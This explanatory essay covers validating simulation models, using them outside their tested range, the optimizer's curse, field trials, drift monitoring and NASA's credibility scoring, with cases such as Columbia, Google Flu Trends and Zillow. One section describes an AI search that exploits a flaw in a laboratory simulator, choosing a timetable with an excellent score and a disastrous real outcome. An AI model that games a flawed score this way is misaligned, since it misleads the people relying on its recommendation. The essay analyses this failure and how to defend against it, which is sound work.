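The usual reply is that validation was never supposed to prove a model true. Responding to an earlier paper by Konikow and John Bredehoeft, Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues argued that engineers want confidence rather than certainty, and that each successful test against new data adds to that confidence. Under the definitions used by NASA and by Oberkampf and Trucano, validation is also a matter of degree, judged for a stated use. Jakeman and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a spectrum. Even Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that observations can confirm a model to varying degrees, so part of the dispute is over what the word "validation" means.

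The reply is convincing when people can test a model often and under the conditions in which they will use it. The laboratory produces a new test every morning, and the manager can separate the two explanations for the 45 minutes by timing the analyser and counting arrivals on the same days. A groundwater forecast may get only one proper test in ten years, after the town has drilled its wells. The critics' warning matters more here, because a close fit to past data can make a forecast seem accurate before anyone has been able to test it.

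Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medical models without relying on philosophy. They hold that a prediction model is never truly validated, because patients differ between hospitals, staff measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. They want more testing, at more places and times, with reports of how much the results vary.

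## Relying on a model outside its tested range

Suppose the corrected laboratory model meets the manager's 10-minute requirement on mornings when 12 to 16 samples arrive each hour. The hospital then plans a new clinic that will raise the morning rush to 20 samples an hour. The program still runs normally at that rate and predicts a mean morning wait of about 90 minutes, but nobody has compared its output with a morning that busy.

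NASA distinguishes a model's limits, the widest range of inputs for which it works, from its domain of validation, where its output has agreed with the referent. The limits can be much wider, so a model that runs under given conditions may never have been tested under them. One good match validates the model only at that point, so engineers have to repeat the comparison with different inputs to establish a domain.

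### When another mechanism takes over

Suppose a sample gives unreliable results after waiting more than two hours, and the ward then has to send a new one. The model leaves this out, but the omission did not affect the tests because even at 16 arrivals an hour, the longest wait is 108 minutes.

At 20 an hour, the queue grows by 10 every hour, so every sample that arrives after 09:00 waits more than two hours. From 11:00, each sample the analyser finishes is too old, and a replacement joins the back of the queue. The queue keeps growing until somebody intervenes, although the model predicts that it will clear by about 03:30 the next morning. The earlier comparisons could not have revealed this, however many mornings they covered, because no sample had waited more than two hours.

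Physical models can also fail outside their tested range, as when a program for incompressible flow is applied to a re-entering spacecraft. NASA adds that treating air as a perfect gas works for many flows below or slightly above the speed of sound but can fail at the high temperatures of atmospheric entry.

### Checking a proposed use

NASA asks users to compare what they want from a model with what its developers have approved it for. The comparison covers the purpose, the assumptions, the range of inputs and the outputs. For the new clinic, it might look like this:

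| | What the tests covered | What the new decision needs | Inside the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Mean wait on ordinary mornings | Mean wait on ordinary mornings | Yes |
| **Assumptions** | No sample waits too long to test | Some samples may wait over two hours | No |
| **Inputs** | 12 to 16 arrivals an hour | 20 arrivals an hour | No |
| **Output** | Within 10 minutes of the true mean | Within 10 minutes of the true mean | Only for the tested inputs |

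The row on assumptions is the most useful. Someone who compared only the arrival rates might think that 20 is close enough to 16.

Checking each input separately can also miss an untested combination. Suppose the manager has tested the model on a quiet Sunday when the analyser stopped for an hour, and on busy mornings when the analyser kept running. A stoppage on a busy morning would still be outside the domain.

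Engineers sometimes have to use a model outside its tested range, as when they design a spacecraft for a planet that no one has visited. NASA allows this but wants teams to extend the tested range whenever they can. A model built on well-understood physics usually deserves more trust outside its range than a formula fitted to a few measurements, as long as the same physics still dominates. The user can at least have the program print a warning when its inputs fall outside the tested range.

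### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described how engineers tried to estimate the damage while Columbia was in orbit.

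They used Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density and V is its speed towards the tile. V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments.

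If shape, density and both speeds stay the same, the predicted depth grows in proportion to the diameter. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so the formula predicts a hole about 7.4 times as deep. Nobody had tested whether real tiles followed this rule for large debris, because nobody believed such a large piece could hit the shuttle.

| Input | Tested or approved range | Columbia analysis | Inside the range? |
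|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 | Yes |
| Foam density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 | No |
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 | No |

The largest test pieces were only a little bigger than a golf ball. During the mission, one estimate of the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test pieces. The board later estimated 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times their volume.

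Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they regarded its estimates as conservative. The formula also did not account for the tile's lower layer, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone all the way through the tiles.

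The first reason was a mistake about the range in which Crater had been validated. Crater had overestimated in tests with small debris, and nobody knew whether it would also do so for a piece hundreds of times larger. CAIB's report describes Crater's precision outside its tested limits as unknown. The second reason was physically sensible, but nobody had calculated or measured whether the stronger layer would stop such a large piece.

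Crater did not predict the accident. The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon rather than tile. For this material, the engineers used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice. It indicated that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the foam would not break through at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this judgment, but nobody did another analysis of the edge.

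Even a physical test covers only the conditions it is run under. After the accident, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a real panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing. It made a hole about 40 centimetres across, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. An earlier shot had only cracked a panel, because a corner of the foam hit it rather than the flat side.

An alarming result from outside a model's tested range is a reason to look for other evidence. The engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. According to CAIB, nobody consulted the more experienced Crater users at another Boeing office. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam.

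The briefing also gave its most important fact only in the last lines of a slide, where the foam was listed as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. The slide's title said that the test data indicated "conservatism". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant. NASA's modelling standard, which drew partly on the board's findings, now requires a visible warning on results from outside a model's permitted limits. Someone who asks an AI to summarize a simulation should ask for the same warning at the top of the summary.

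### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

A user who searches for the best plan can end up trusting a model where it is most wrong. Even a model that is right on average will overrate some plans and underrate others, and the overrated ones are more likely to rank first.

Suppose two plans are each worth 50 points, and the model gives each a score of either 40 or 60 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one plan scores 60 in three cases out of four. The average top score is therefore

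0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55

The user can expect to be disappointed by 5 points, although the model has no bias towards either plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

The effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose all of them are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s. The top scorer's average excess over its true value is then:

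| Number of plans | Average overrating of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |

An AI system can easily produce 1,000 plans. If the errors in the model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring plan's score will be about 32 points too high.

The effect doesn't depend on the plans being equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, but its true value is no higher. The model must therefore overrate the chosen plan by at least as much as it overrates the truly best one. An unbiased model overrates the truly best plan by zero on average, so it overrates the chosen plan by zero or more on average.

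The overrating shrinks when the plans differ in true value. With three plans whose true values are s apart, it is 0.54s, and the top scorer is the best plan 73% of the time. With gaps of 2s, it falls to 0.21s, and the top scorer is best 92% of the time. The original paper gave much smaller figures, 0.22s and 0.05s, because its simulation code contained an error. A consultant noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler published a correction (2007).

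Real experiments have the same problem. Companies often test many changes to a product on randomly chosen users and launch the ones that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the measured benefits of the launched changes are often too high. The manager should therefore expect the chosen remedy to work somewhat less well than it did in the trial, even if the trial was fair.

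### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines the model's score with what the user already knows about similar plans. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula is:

corrected value = m + t² / (t² + s²) × (score − m)

Here m is the average true value of such plans, t is the standard deviation of their true values and s is the standard deviation of the model's errors. Suppose m is 50, and t and s are both 10. A plan that scores 75 then has a corrected value of

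50 + 100 / (100 + 100) × (75 − 50) = 62.5

The correction removes half of a high-scoring plan's apparent advantage, because a high score is as likely to reflect a model error as a good plan. If the assumptions are right, a user who picks the plan with the highest corrected value will not be disappointed on average.

This correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking if the model is equally accurate for every plan. If accuracy varies, the correction can favour a plan with a lower but more reliable score, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Suppose a second plan scores 70 and the standard deviation of its error is 5. Its corrected value is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66, so it now beats the plan that scored 75.

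Ben-Haim asks where the user is supposed to get these probabilities. The best source is usually a record of how similar plans turned out, but a new kind of plan may have no such record. The choice of prior can change the decision. Lowering the prior average from 50 to 40 reduces the first plan's corrected value from 62.5 to 57.5, so someone who needed at least 60 points would reject it.

Ben-Haim suggests instead asking how large an error each plan could tolerate and still be good enough. If the user needs 55 points, the first plan has a margin of 20 points, or two standard deviations of its error. The second has a margin of 15 points, or three standard deviations of its error, so it is the safer choice. This method doesn't require a prior average, but the user still has to estimate how accurate each score is.

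### Errors that all the plans share

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the same mistake affects every plan. In Smith and Winkler's example, different plans for developing an oil field all rely on one estimate of how much oil it contains. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

Suppose s is 10 and half of the variance in the model's errors is common to all the plans. Only the other half can affect which plan is chosen, and its standard deviation is 10 × √0.5, or about 7.1. With ten equally good plans, the average overrating falls from 15.4 points to about 10.9. The thousands of plans an AI produces are often variations on a few ideas, so the model's errors on them probably have much in common, and the figures in the table may be too high for them.

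But shared errors can still ruin the decision. If the oil field is nearly empty, the company will lose money on every plan, even if it ranks them perfectly. The correction for the winning score would not reveal the shared error, because choosing between the plans did not cause it.

### When a search exploits a flaw

A specific flaw in a simulator is more dangerous than random errors, because a search can find the plans whose scores it inflates most.

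The earlier, hourly-step version of the laboratory program, for example, counts the queue only at the start of each hour. On ordinary mornings, it predicts a mean wait of 24 minutes, but the actual mean is 36 minutes.

Suppose the manager asks an AI to find the courier timetable with the shortest predicted wait. The best timetable by that measure delivers all 42 morning samples at 07:01. The program finds no queue at 07:00, so it predicts no wait for any of them. In reality, the last sample would wait 41 × 6 = 246 minutes, and the mean wait would be 123 minutes, more than three times as long as with no change.

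The AI could exploit the flaw without knowing about it or intending to cheat, just by trying enough timetables and keeping the one with the best score. A longer search makes this kind of failure more likely. The Bayesian correction offers little protection because it assumes that the 12-minute error on ordinary timetables is typical of all timetables.

### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics offers physical evidence of how well success in simulation carries over to the real world. Engineers often train a robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, in a simulator because practice there is fast and doesn't damage anything.

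In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation to make a robot arm push a puck to a target. The policy failed in all six trials on the real robot. The researchers then used the simulator only to teach the robot varied ways of exploring the task. The robot tried these out in the real world, and a policy trained on the resulting data succeeded in all six trials.

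Exploring worked better because it needs less precision than solving the task. A push that misses the target still provides data on how the real puck moves. Six trials are too few to give accurate success rates, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment does not show whether the first policy exploited a particular flaw or whether the real puck simply moved differently from the simulated one.

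Simulators can also be good at comparing policies. *Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of a policy for pushing a T-shaped block into position, each from a different stage of training, with 60 trials per version on a real robot. The simulator ranked them in the same order as the physical tests, though its success rates sometimes differed. In a related experiment, a policy trained on 30 human demonstrations succeeded about 57% of the time. If that figure also came from 60 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 69%.

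This simulator was therefore useful for choosing which version to try next, but not for predicting a success rate. Its scoring method would also be risky in a larger search. The physical tests required the block to reach the target, whereas the simulator counted an attempt as a success when the policy's own estimate of its progress passed 90%. A search over thousands of candidates could favour policies that produced high estimates without moving the block to the target.

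### Protecting the decision

One defence is to limit the search to conditions in which people have tested the model. The manager could allow only timetables that spread deliveries evenly within each hour and never exceed 16 samples an hour. This would rule out the 07:01 delivery, but it might also rule out a new idea that works. The manager can save such ideas for a physical trial, which may also show how to improve the simulator.

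Considering fewer plans is a poorer defence. Cutting the number of plans from 1,000 to 10 reduces the average overrating from 3.2s to 1.5s, but it discards 990 plans, some of which may be excellent. If the errors are random, it is usually better to search widely and correct the winning score.

Another defence is to penalize uncertainty. For example, the search could subtract two standard deviations from each score. The plan that scored 75 with a standard deviation of 10 would get 55, and the plan that scored 70 with a standard deviation of 5 would get 60. But this works only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. The hourly program would predict a wait of zero for the 07:01 delivery every time, so its predictions would show no uncertainty. Running several different models and penalizing plans on which they disagree can expose some of these errors.

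The user should also score the finalists with an independent model that was not used in the search. Suppose ten plans are each worth 50 and s is 10. The winner will score about 65 on the first model, but it will average 50 on an unbiased second model with independent errors, because the second model's errors did not affect which plan won. The user should rely on the second score and investigate any unusually large drop.

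The second model has to avoid the assumption that causes the first model's error. A version of the laboratory program with quarter-hour steps would also predict no wait for the 07:01 delivery, because its queue would also be empty at 07:00. A program that follows each sample from arrival to testing would give the correct mean of 123 minutes.

The manager also has to keep the second model out of the search. If the manager keeps asking the AI for new plans until one scores well on both models, the search will start to favour plans that benefit from errors in both. Even if the manager uses the second model only to pick the best of three equally good finalists, it will overrate the winner by an average of 0.85 times the standard deviation of its errors.

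## Field trials, staged use and monitoring

Some errors appear only when people carry out a plan. Couriers may ignore a new timetable, for example, or wards may order more tests once results come back faster. A field trial can reveal such problems before the whole plan takes effect, but it costs money and delays the benefit, so the manager has to decide whether it is worth running.

### What a trial is worth

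Suppose a plan gains $100,000 if its model is right and loses $300,000 if it is wrong, and the manager puts the probability that it is right at 0.8. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000

A trial that settles the matter would let the manager go ahead only if the model is right, which is worth

0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000

The trial is therefore worth up to $60,000. If it costs more, the manager should act without it. Decision theorists call this figure the value of information, and Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966.

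Real trials sometimes give the wrong verdict. Suppose the verdict is right 90% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. The chance that the plan is good and passes is then 0.72, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.02. Acting only after a pass is worth 0.72 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $300,000 = $66,000. This is $46,000 more than acting without a trial, so the trial is worth $46,000.

| How often the verdict is right | Value of following it | Worth of the trial |
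|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 90% | $66,000 | $46,000 |
| 70% | $38,000 | $18,000 |
| 57% | $20,000 | About zero |

Below about 57%, the plan would still be worth carrying out after failing its trial. The manager would therefore go ahead whatever the result, so the trial would not be worth paying for.

Strict trials can also cost money by rejecting good plans. Each percentage point added to the chance that a good plan fails its trial costs $800 on average, compared with $600 for each point added to the chance that a bad plan passes. The first figure is higher because this plan is four times as likely to be good as bad, which outweighs the fact that a bad plan loses three times as much as a good one gains.

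All these figures depend on the probability of 0.8. At 0.99, a perfect trial is worth only $3,000. At 0.75, where acting and doing nothing are equally attractive, it is worth $75,000. The manager should take the probability from a record of similar plans, not from the AI that wrote this one, or try a range if there is no record. A perfect trial is worth at least $30,000 for any probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so one that costs $10,000 is worth running even if people disagree about the exact probability within that range.

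The cost of a trial includes the delay. If the plan would pay off evenly over one year and then become obsolete, a one-month trial means losing about $6,700 in expected gains.

### Experimenting when the simulator may be wrong

*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who has a simulator built from past data and can also run experiments in the real world. The past data may mislead because conditions have changed since, or because whoever made the earlier decisions knew something that the data omit. If health officials sent HIV testing vans only where they already suspected many cases, the planner cannot use the records to separate the effect of sending a van from the effect of choosing that neighbourhood. Randomized experiments can correct both problems, but they cannot help if the simulator's equations are the wrong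 kind for the system.

Following the simulator's best plan and updating the simulator from the results can leave its errors uncorrected, as an example in an earlier version of the paper shows. In a simulated city of 40 zones, eight teams a day test people for HIV. A wall with one gap divides the city, and the simulator's data all come from clinics on one side. The simulator estimates a 2% infection rate on the far side, but one cluster there has a rate of 30%. Teams that follow the simulator stay on the near side, so their results almost never correct the estimate. After 400 days, they have found 58% as many cases as a planner who knew the true infection rates would have. Designed experiments that send teams through the gap raise this to 85%.

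That version chooses the experiments that most reduce uncertainty about the plan's value, rather than uncertainty in general. In a simplified form, each unknown quantity adds

g² / (1/σ² + n/v)

to the variance of the predicted value. Here g is how much the prediction changes when the quantity changes by one unit, σ is the standard deviation of the planner's current estimate, n is the number of new measurements and v is the variance of a single measurement.

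Suppose the standard deviation is 1 an hour for the laboratory manager's estimate of morning arrivals and 0.1 minutes for the estimate of the analyser's time per sample. One more arrival an hour adds 9 minutes to the mean morning wait, so arrivals contribute 9² × 1² = 81 to the variance of the predicted wait. One more minute per sample would add 21 minutes, so the analyser's time contributes only 21² × 0.1² = 4.4. The manager should therefore count arrivals first. If v is 1, counting on four mornings reduces the 81 to 16.2, and the standard deviation of the predicted wait falls from about 9 minutes to 4.5. Timing the analyser perfectly instead would leave it at 9 minutes.

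Experiments can take a long time to pay for themselves. The earlier version's other example is a simulated business with five vending machines, in which the simulator predicts less than half the true demand at two of them. Ordinary sales don't reveal the error, because a machine stocked with 20 drinks cannot sell more than 20. Over 100 days, a planner who experimented from the start earned 77% of the ideal profit, while one who only updated the simulator earned 89%. Over 800 days they earned about the same, and over 1,600 days the experimenter earned 75% and the other planner 71%.

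The revised version drops the HIV example and simulates 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. It also gives the planner a budget that limits how much profit the experiments may put at risk, as estimated by the simulator. Experiments cost money, and the paper's main result is that they add value only when ordinary operating data leave open a question whose answer would change the best action, or when the system is changing and updates from those data lag behind.

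| Situation | Result compared with keeping the original plan |
|---|---|
| Stocking mistakes are cheap | No strategy gains more than about 3% |
| Mistakes are expensive and demand shifts at few machines | Updating from ordinary sales does best, usually gaining 12% to 18% |
| Mistakes are expensive and demand shifts at many machines | Experimenting gains a median of 72%, and updating alone 51% |
| Mistakes are expensive and nothing has changed | Experimenting costs about 2%, and two strategies that keep exploring without a budget lose 16% to 96% |

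(The middle two rows are for shifts in demand that ordinary sales do not show directly.)

A tight budget limits losses but also reduces the chance of noticing that something has changed. Large operations get more value from the same budget, because a test on a few machines can improve the stocking of every similar machine.

Where mistakes were expensive and the shift was broad, picking experiments by their simulated gain did no better than placing them at random, which undercuts the earlier version's advice. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to experiment and for pricing each test. Random placement might do worse in a case like the HIV example, where the error lies in one hard-to-reach area. All of these worlds are simulated, so a real business should not expect the same percentages.

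### Correcting the simulator between trials

A trial can also improve the simulator before the next trial. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent learns to program a two-armed robot. It builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace and practises there on tasks of its own invention. It then gets five trials on the real robot, which take about 10 minutes in all for each task. After each trial, the agent works through these steps:

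1. It replays the program that the robot has just run in the simulator.
2. If the simulated robot behaves differently in a way that matters, it changes the simulator and replays the program until the two agree.
3. It writes down several possible explanations for what went wrong, with a repair for each.
4. It tests the repairs in the corrected simulator, both on the failed attempt and on related tasks.
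5. It chooses one repair, or keeps the existing code, for the next real trial.

Matching the simulator to a failed trial only calibrates it, so after the five trials the researchers froze the robot's library of skills and ran ten new trials for each of three tasks: putting plates in a box, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The robot succeeded in 26 of the 30 new trials, while the best rival method succeeded in 3.

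The replays account for only part of this. In a separate comparison on barcode tasks, which used a second simulator in place of the real robot, the full system succeeded 85% of the time. That rate fell to 58% without simulated tests of the repairs and to 24% without the initial practice. Hu and colleagues used one type of robot, and a person had to reset the scene after every trial.

Another robot study gives a good reason to begin real trials early. In *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026), an AI agent wrote programs for plugging in a charger. A program refined only in simulation failed all 30 of its real trials because the robot could not grasp the plug. The researchers suspect the cause was the depth camera, which has blind spots at close range that the simulated camera lacked. A program developed on the real robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. When the agent could also use simulation as it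 chose, the resulting program succeeded in all 30. Each result comes from a single development run. The agent that worked only in simulation also received human demonstrations at the start rather than on request, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### Introducing a plan in stages

An organization can limit how much depends on a plan at first. The lowest-risk way to begin is to run the plan in parallel with current practice, without acting on it. For a month, the laboratory model could predict each morning's wait while the staff work as usual, so a wrong prediction would harm nobody. But because nothing changes during a parallel run, it cannot show how people will respond to a change.

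In a small, reversible pilot, the manager could try a courier timetable that moves two samples an hour out of the rush, and go back to the old one the next day if it caused trouble.

The pilot needs a comparison group. If the mean wait falls from 45 minutes to 30 during the pilot, part of the fall may be due to a quiet month at the hospital rather than the new timetable. If the manager tosses a coin each day to choose between the old and new timetables, both are tested in the same month. Waits might then average 30 minutes with the new timetable and 38 with the old, a reduction of 8 minutes rather than 15. With 16 mornings on each timetable and the standard deviation of 12 minutes measured earlier, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 17 minutes, so the manager cannot yet be sure that the new timetable helps.

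Choosing each morning's timetable by coin toss works because the queue clears every afternoon and one morning's timetable does not affect the next. Where effects last longer, separate sites have to serve as the comparison group.

Before the pilot starts, the manager should also fix the rules for ending it. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes it more likely that the pilot will appear to show an effect that does not exist. With a single test at the usual 5% level, a timetable that makes no difference appears to make one 5% of the time. With a test after each of five equal batches of data, this rises to about 14%.

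Stopping because of harm needs a separate rule that applies from the first day. The manager might write: "Stop at once if any urgent sample waits more than an hour. Otherwise run for 64 mornings, and adopt the timetable if the whole interval for the saving is above 5 minutes." Parikh and colleagues point out that fixing the sample, the period and the random assignment in advance also lets the planner estimate the experiment's cost before starting.

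### Plans that nobody can undo

Reversibility changes the value of a trial. Suppose the manager could spot the failing $300,000 plan after a month and cancel it, having lost only $25,000. Acting at once would then be worth

0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $25,000 = $75,000

A perfect trial would add only $5,000. The first month of the plan already serves as a trial, so the manager can start with modest evidence and watch closely.

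With an irreversible plan, the whole loss is at stake from the first day. Acting beats doing nothing only if the probability that the model is right exceeds

loss / (gain + loss)

For a possible gain of $100,000, the break-even probability of success is 20% if the possible loss is $25,000, 75% if it is $300,000 and 99% if it is $9.9 million.

Trials can rarely justify 99% confidence that a plan will work. Even if every trial succeeds, it takes about 300 of them to be 95% confident that the plan fails less than 1% of the time. An irreversible plan may allow only one attempt. Engineers could test the whole base of the Sleipner A platform only by lowering it into the fjord, and the test destroyed it. Confidence in such plans has to come from tests of parts, similar projects and generous safety margins.

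Making the plan more reversible is often easier than finding that evidence. The hospital could rent a second analyser for three months before buying one. The manager could also ask the AI to state what it would cost to stop each plan after a month.

Some losses are irreversible because they end the experiment. In the vending study, businesses that explored without a budget went bankrupt most often when few machines had changed, and they could no longer use what they had learned.

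### Watching for drift

A plan that passes its trial can fail later because the world changes. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between those inputs and the real outcome.

Monitoring inputs gives the earliest warning. If 18 samples an hour start arriving at the laboratory, a count will show the same morning that the model is being used outside its tested range. Prediction errors can reveal changes that the inputs do not, such as an ageing analyser. A large error on one morning is weak evidence of a change, but the standard error of the average over 16 mornings is only 3 minutes. If the manager investigates whenever the average error over the last 16 mornings reaches 6 minutes, a lasting change of 12 minutes would trigger an investigation after about eight mornings. This rule would also produce an occasional false alarm.

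A prediction is harder to check once staff act on it. If the model predicts a long queue and staff borrow a second machine, the short queue that follows does not show that the model was wrong. Keeping the old arrangement on a few randomly chosen mornings allows a fair comparison, as long as this puts no patient at risk.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google began using people's searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Its estimates appeared a week or two before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The service missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009 (*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*), and Google updated the model that September. Researchers from Google and the CDC then checked the updated model and noted a strong correlation between the service's estimates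 and the official data (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

Google Flu Trends overestimated flu prevalence by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, suspect that Google's own improvements to its search engine were a cause of this drift. In June 2011 the search engine began to suggest related searches, and by February 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone with a cough might then search for flu, which would raise the estimate even if no more people were ill.

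The evidence for this is indirect, because Google never published the search terms the model used. Alarming news coverage, which others blamed, cannot easily explain errors that lasted two years. Drift was probably not the only fault. Google had chosen its original terms from 50 million candidates to fit just 1,152 data points, so some may have matched only because they also peak in winter, like the searches about high school basketball that the developers had to remove.

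Weekly monitoring would have revealed the problem with Google Flu Trends early. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. Even if all eight exceptions fell in the first 30 weeks, the estimates were too high in the other 22. If high and low errors were equally likely and independent, the chance of at least 22 high weeks would be under 1%. Errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so the actual chance was higher, but the pattern was still reason enough to investigate. Even with the delay in official data, someone keeping a tally would have noticed by April 2012, ten months before the errors made headlines. Google revised the model in August 2013.

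The same official data could have corrected the estimates. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, adjusted each new estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC figures. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, which change as late reports arrive. They argue that the service deserved a better reputation, which seems fair for a supplement to official data. However, they worked out this correction after Google had closed the service in 2015.

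### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business needed accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

The company expanded rapidly in 2021. Zillow Group's *Exhibit 99.2* (2021) shows that its inventory rose from $491 million in December 2020 to $3.76 billion in September 2021. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes from July to September and sold only 3,032.

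On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast at least $240 million of further losses in the next quarter. Barton said the company was closing the business because home prices had been far less predictable than it had expected.

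There are rival explanations. Zillow blamed a renovation backlog and limited capacity when it paused buying in October, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Fortune argued that homes are hard to resell quickly in any case because buying and selling them involves so much friction. Online Marketplaces' *A "Tough Day" at Zillow as Rich Barton Drops iBuying Bombshell* noted that the business had made a profit in only one quarter, early in the pandemic.

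The accounts support more than one of these explanations. The $304 million write-down is direct evidence that Zillow paid too much for homes. But its homes division lost $422 million before tax that quarter, so it would have lost about $118 million even without the write-down, roughly as much as in the whole first half of the year. Better forecasts alone might therefore not have saved the division. The backlog probably made the forecasts worse too, since a three-month delay in repairs means forecasting a home's sale price three months further ahead.

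Sellers' choices may have added to the losses. An owner who knows the local market is more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the company would tend to buy the homes its model overvalued, much as a search tends to select overrated plans. A parallel run would not have revealed this, because owners would not have received the model's offers.

Completed sales would have given the clearest warning but also the latest, because a home bought in July might not sell until the following January. Zillow could have detected the problem sooner by estimating the resale price of every unsold home each week and comparing it with the price paid, city by city. That would probably have exposed the losses during the third quarter, when the company was still buying three homes for every one it sold. YipitData, which sells market data and has an interest in promoting it, says its tracking of Zillow's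 purchases and sales correctly indicated that the company had mispriced homes. The public record does not show what Zillow's staff were watching.

A limit on unsold homes would have protected Zillow even if every warning came late. The write-down was about 7.5% of what the inventory would otherwise have been worth. If Zillow had kept its inventory at the December level until it knew how its recent purchases had sold, a 7.5% write-down would have cost about $37 million.

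## Scoring and reporting a model's credibility

By now the laboratory manager has test results for the program, counts of arrivals, a comparison with measured waits and a list of doubtful assumptions. The hospital directors who have to approve a second analyser won't read all of this, so they need a short account of how strong the evidence is and what nobody has tested.

### NASA's standard

The most important fact in the Columbia briefing appeared in the last lines of a slide, which is one reason NASA has rules for such summaries. NASA wrote its modelling standard in response to a 2004 report on how the accident board's findings applied to the whole agency. Work began in May 2005, and NASA issued the first full version in July 2008, according to *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, by Zang, Barth and colleagues. Zang chaired the working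 group that developed the standard.

To work out how much depends on the model, a project first rates influence and consequence, as in V&V 40, here on five-point scales. The two ratings place the model in a red, yellow or green box on a grid. Red models are clear candidates for the whole standard, yellow ones are left to managers' discretion, and green ones have no pressing need for it. The laboratory model would be red for the analyser purchase if it were the only evidence, but yellow at most for ranking remedies to study.

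The project then scores the evidence on eleven factors. Five concern how the team built the model: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review and management of the process, such as keeping track of versions. The other six concern a particular use of it: whether that use suits the model, input pedigree, uncertainty, robustness, and again review and management. (Robustness here means how well the team knows which inputs the result is sensitive to.)

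Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, and 0 always means insufficient evidence. The table shows levels 1 to 4 for validation, with the evidence each might require for the claim that two analysers would end the morning queue.

| Level | What NASA requires | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear intended use, and a conceptual model that addresses it | Staff confirm that the model includes the morning rush |
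| 2 | Some important outputs match measurements from a similar system | Predicted waits match the log with one analyser |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | Predictions match during a trial with two analysers |
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range | Predictions match with two analysers in every season, including days with stoppages |

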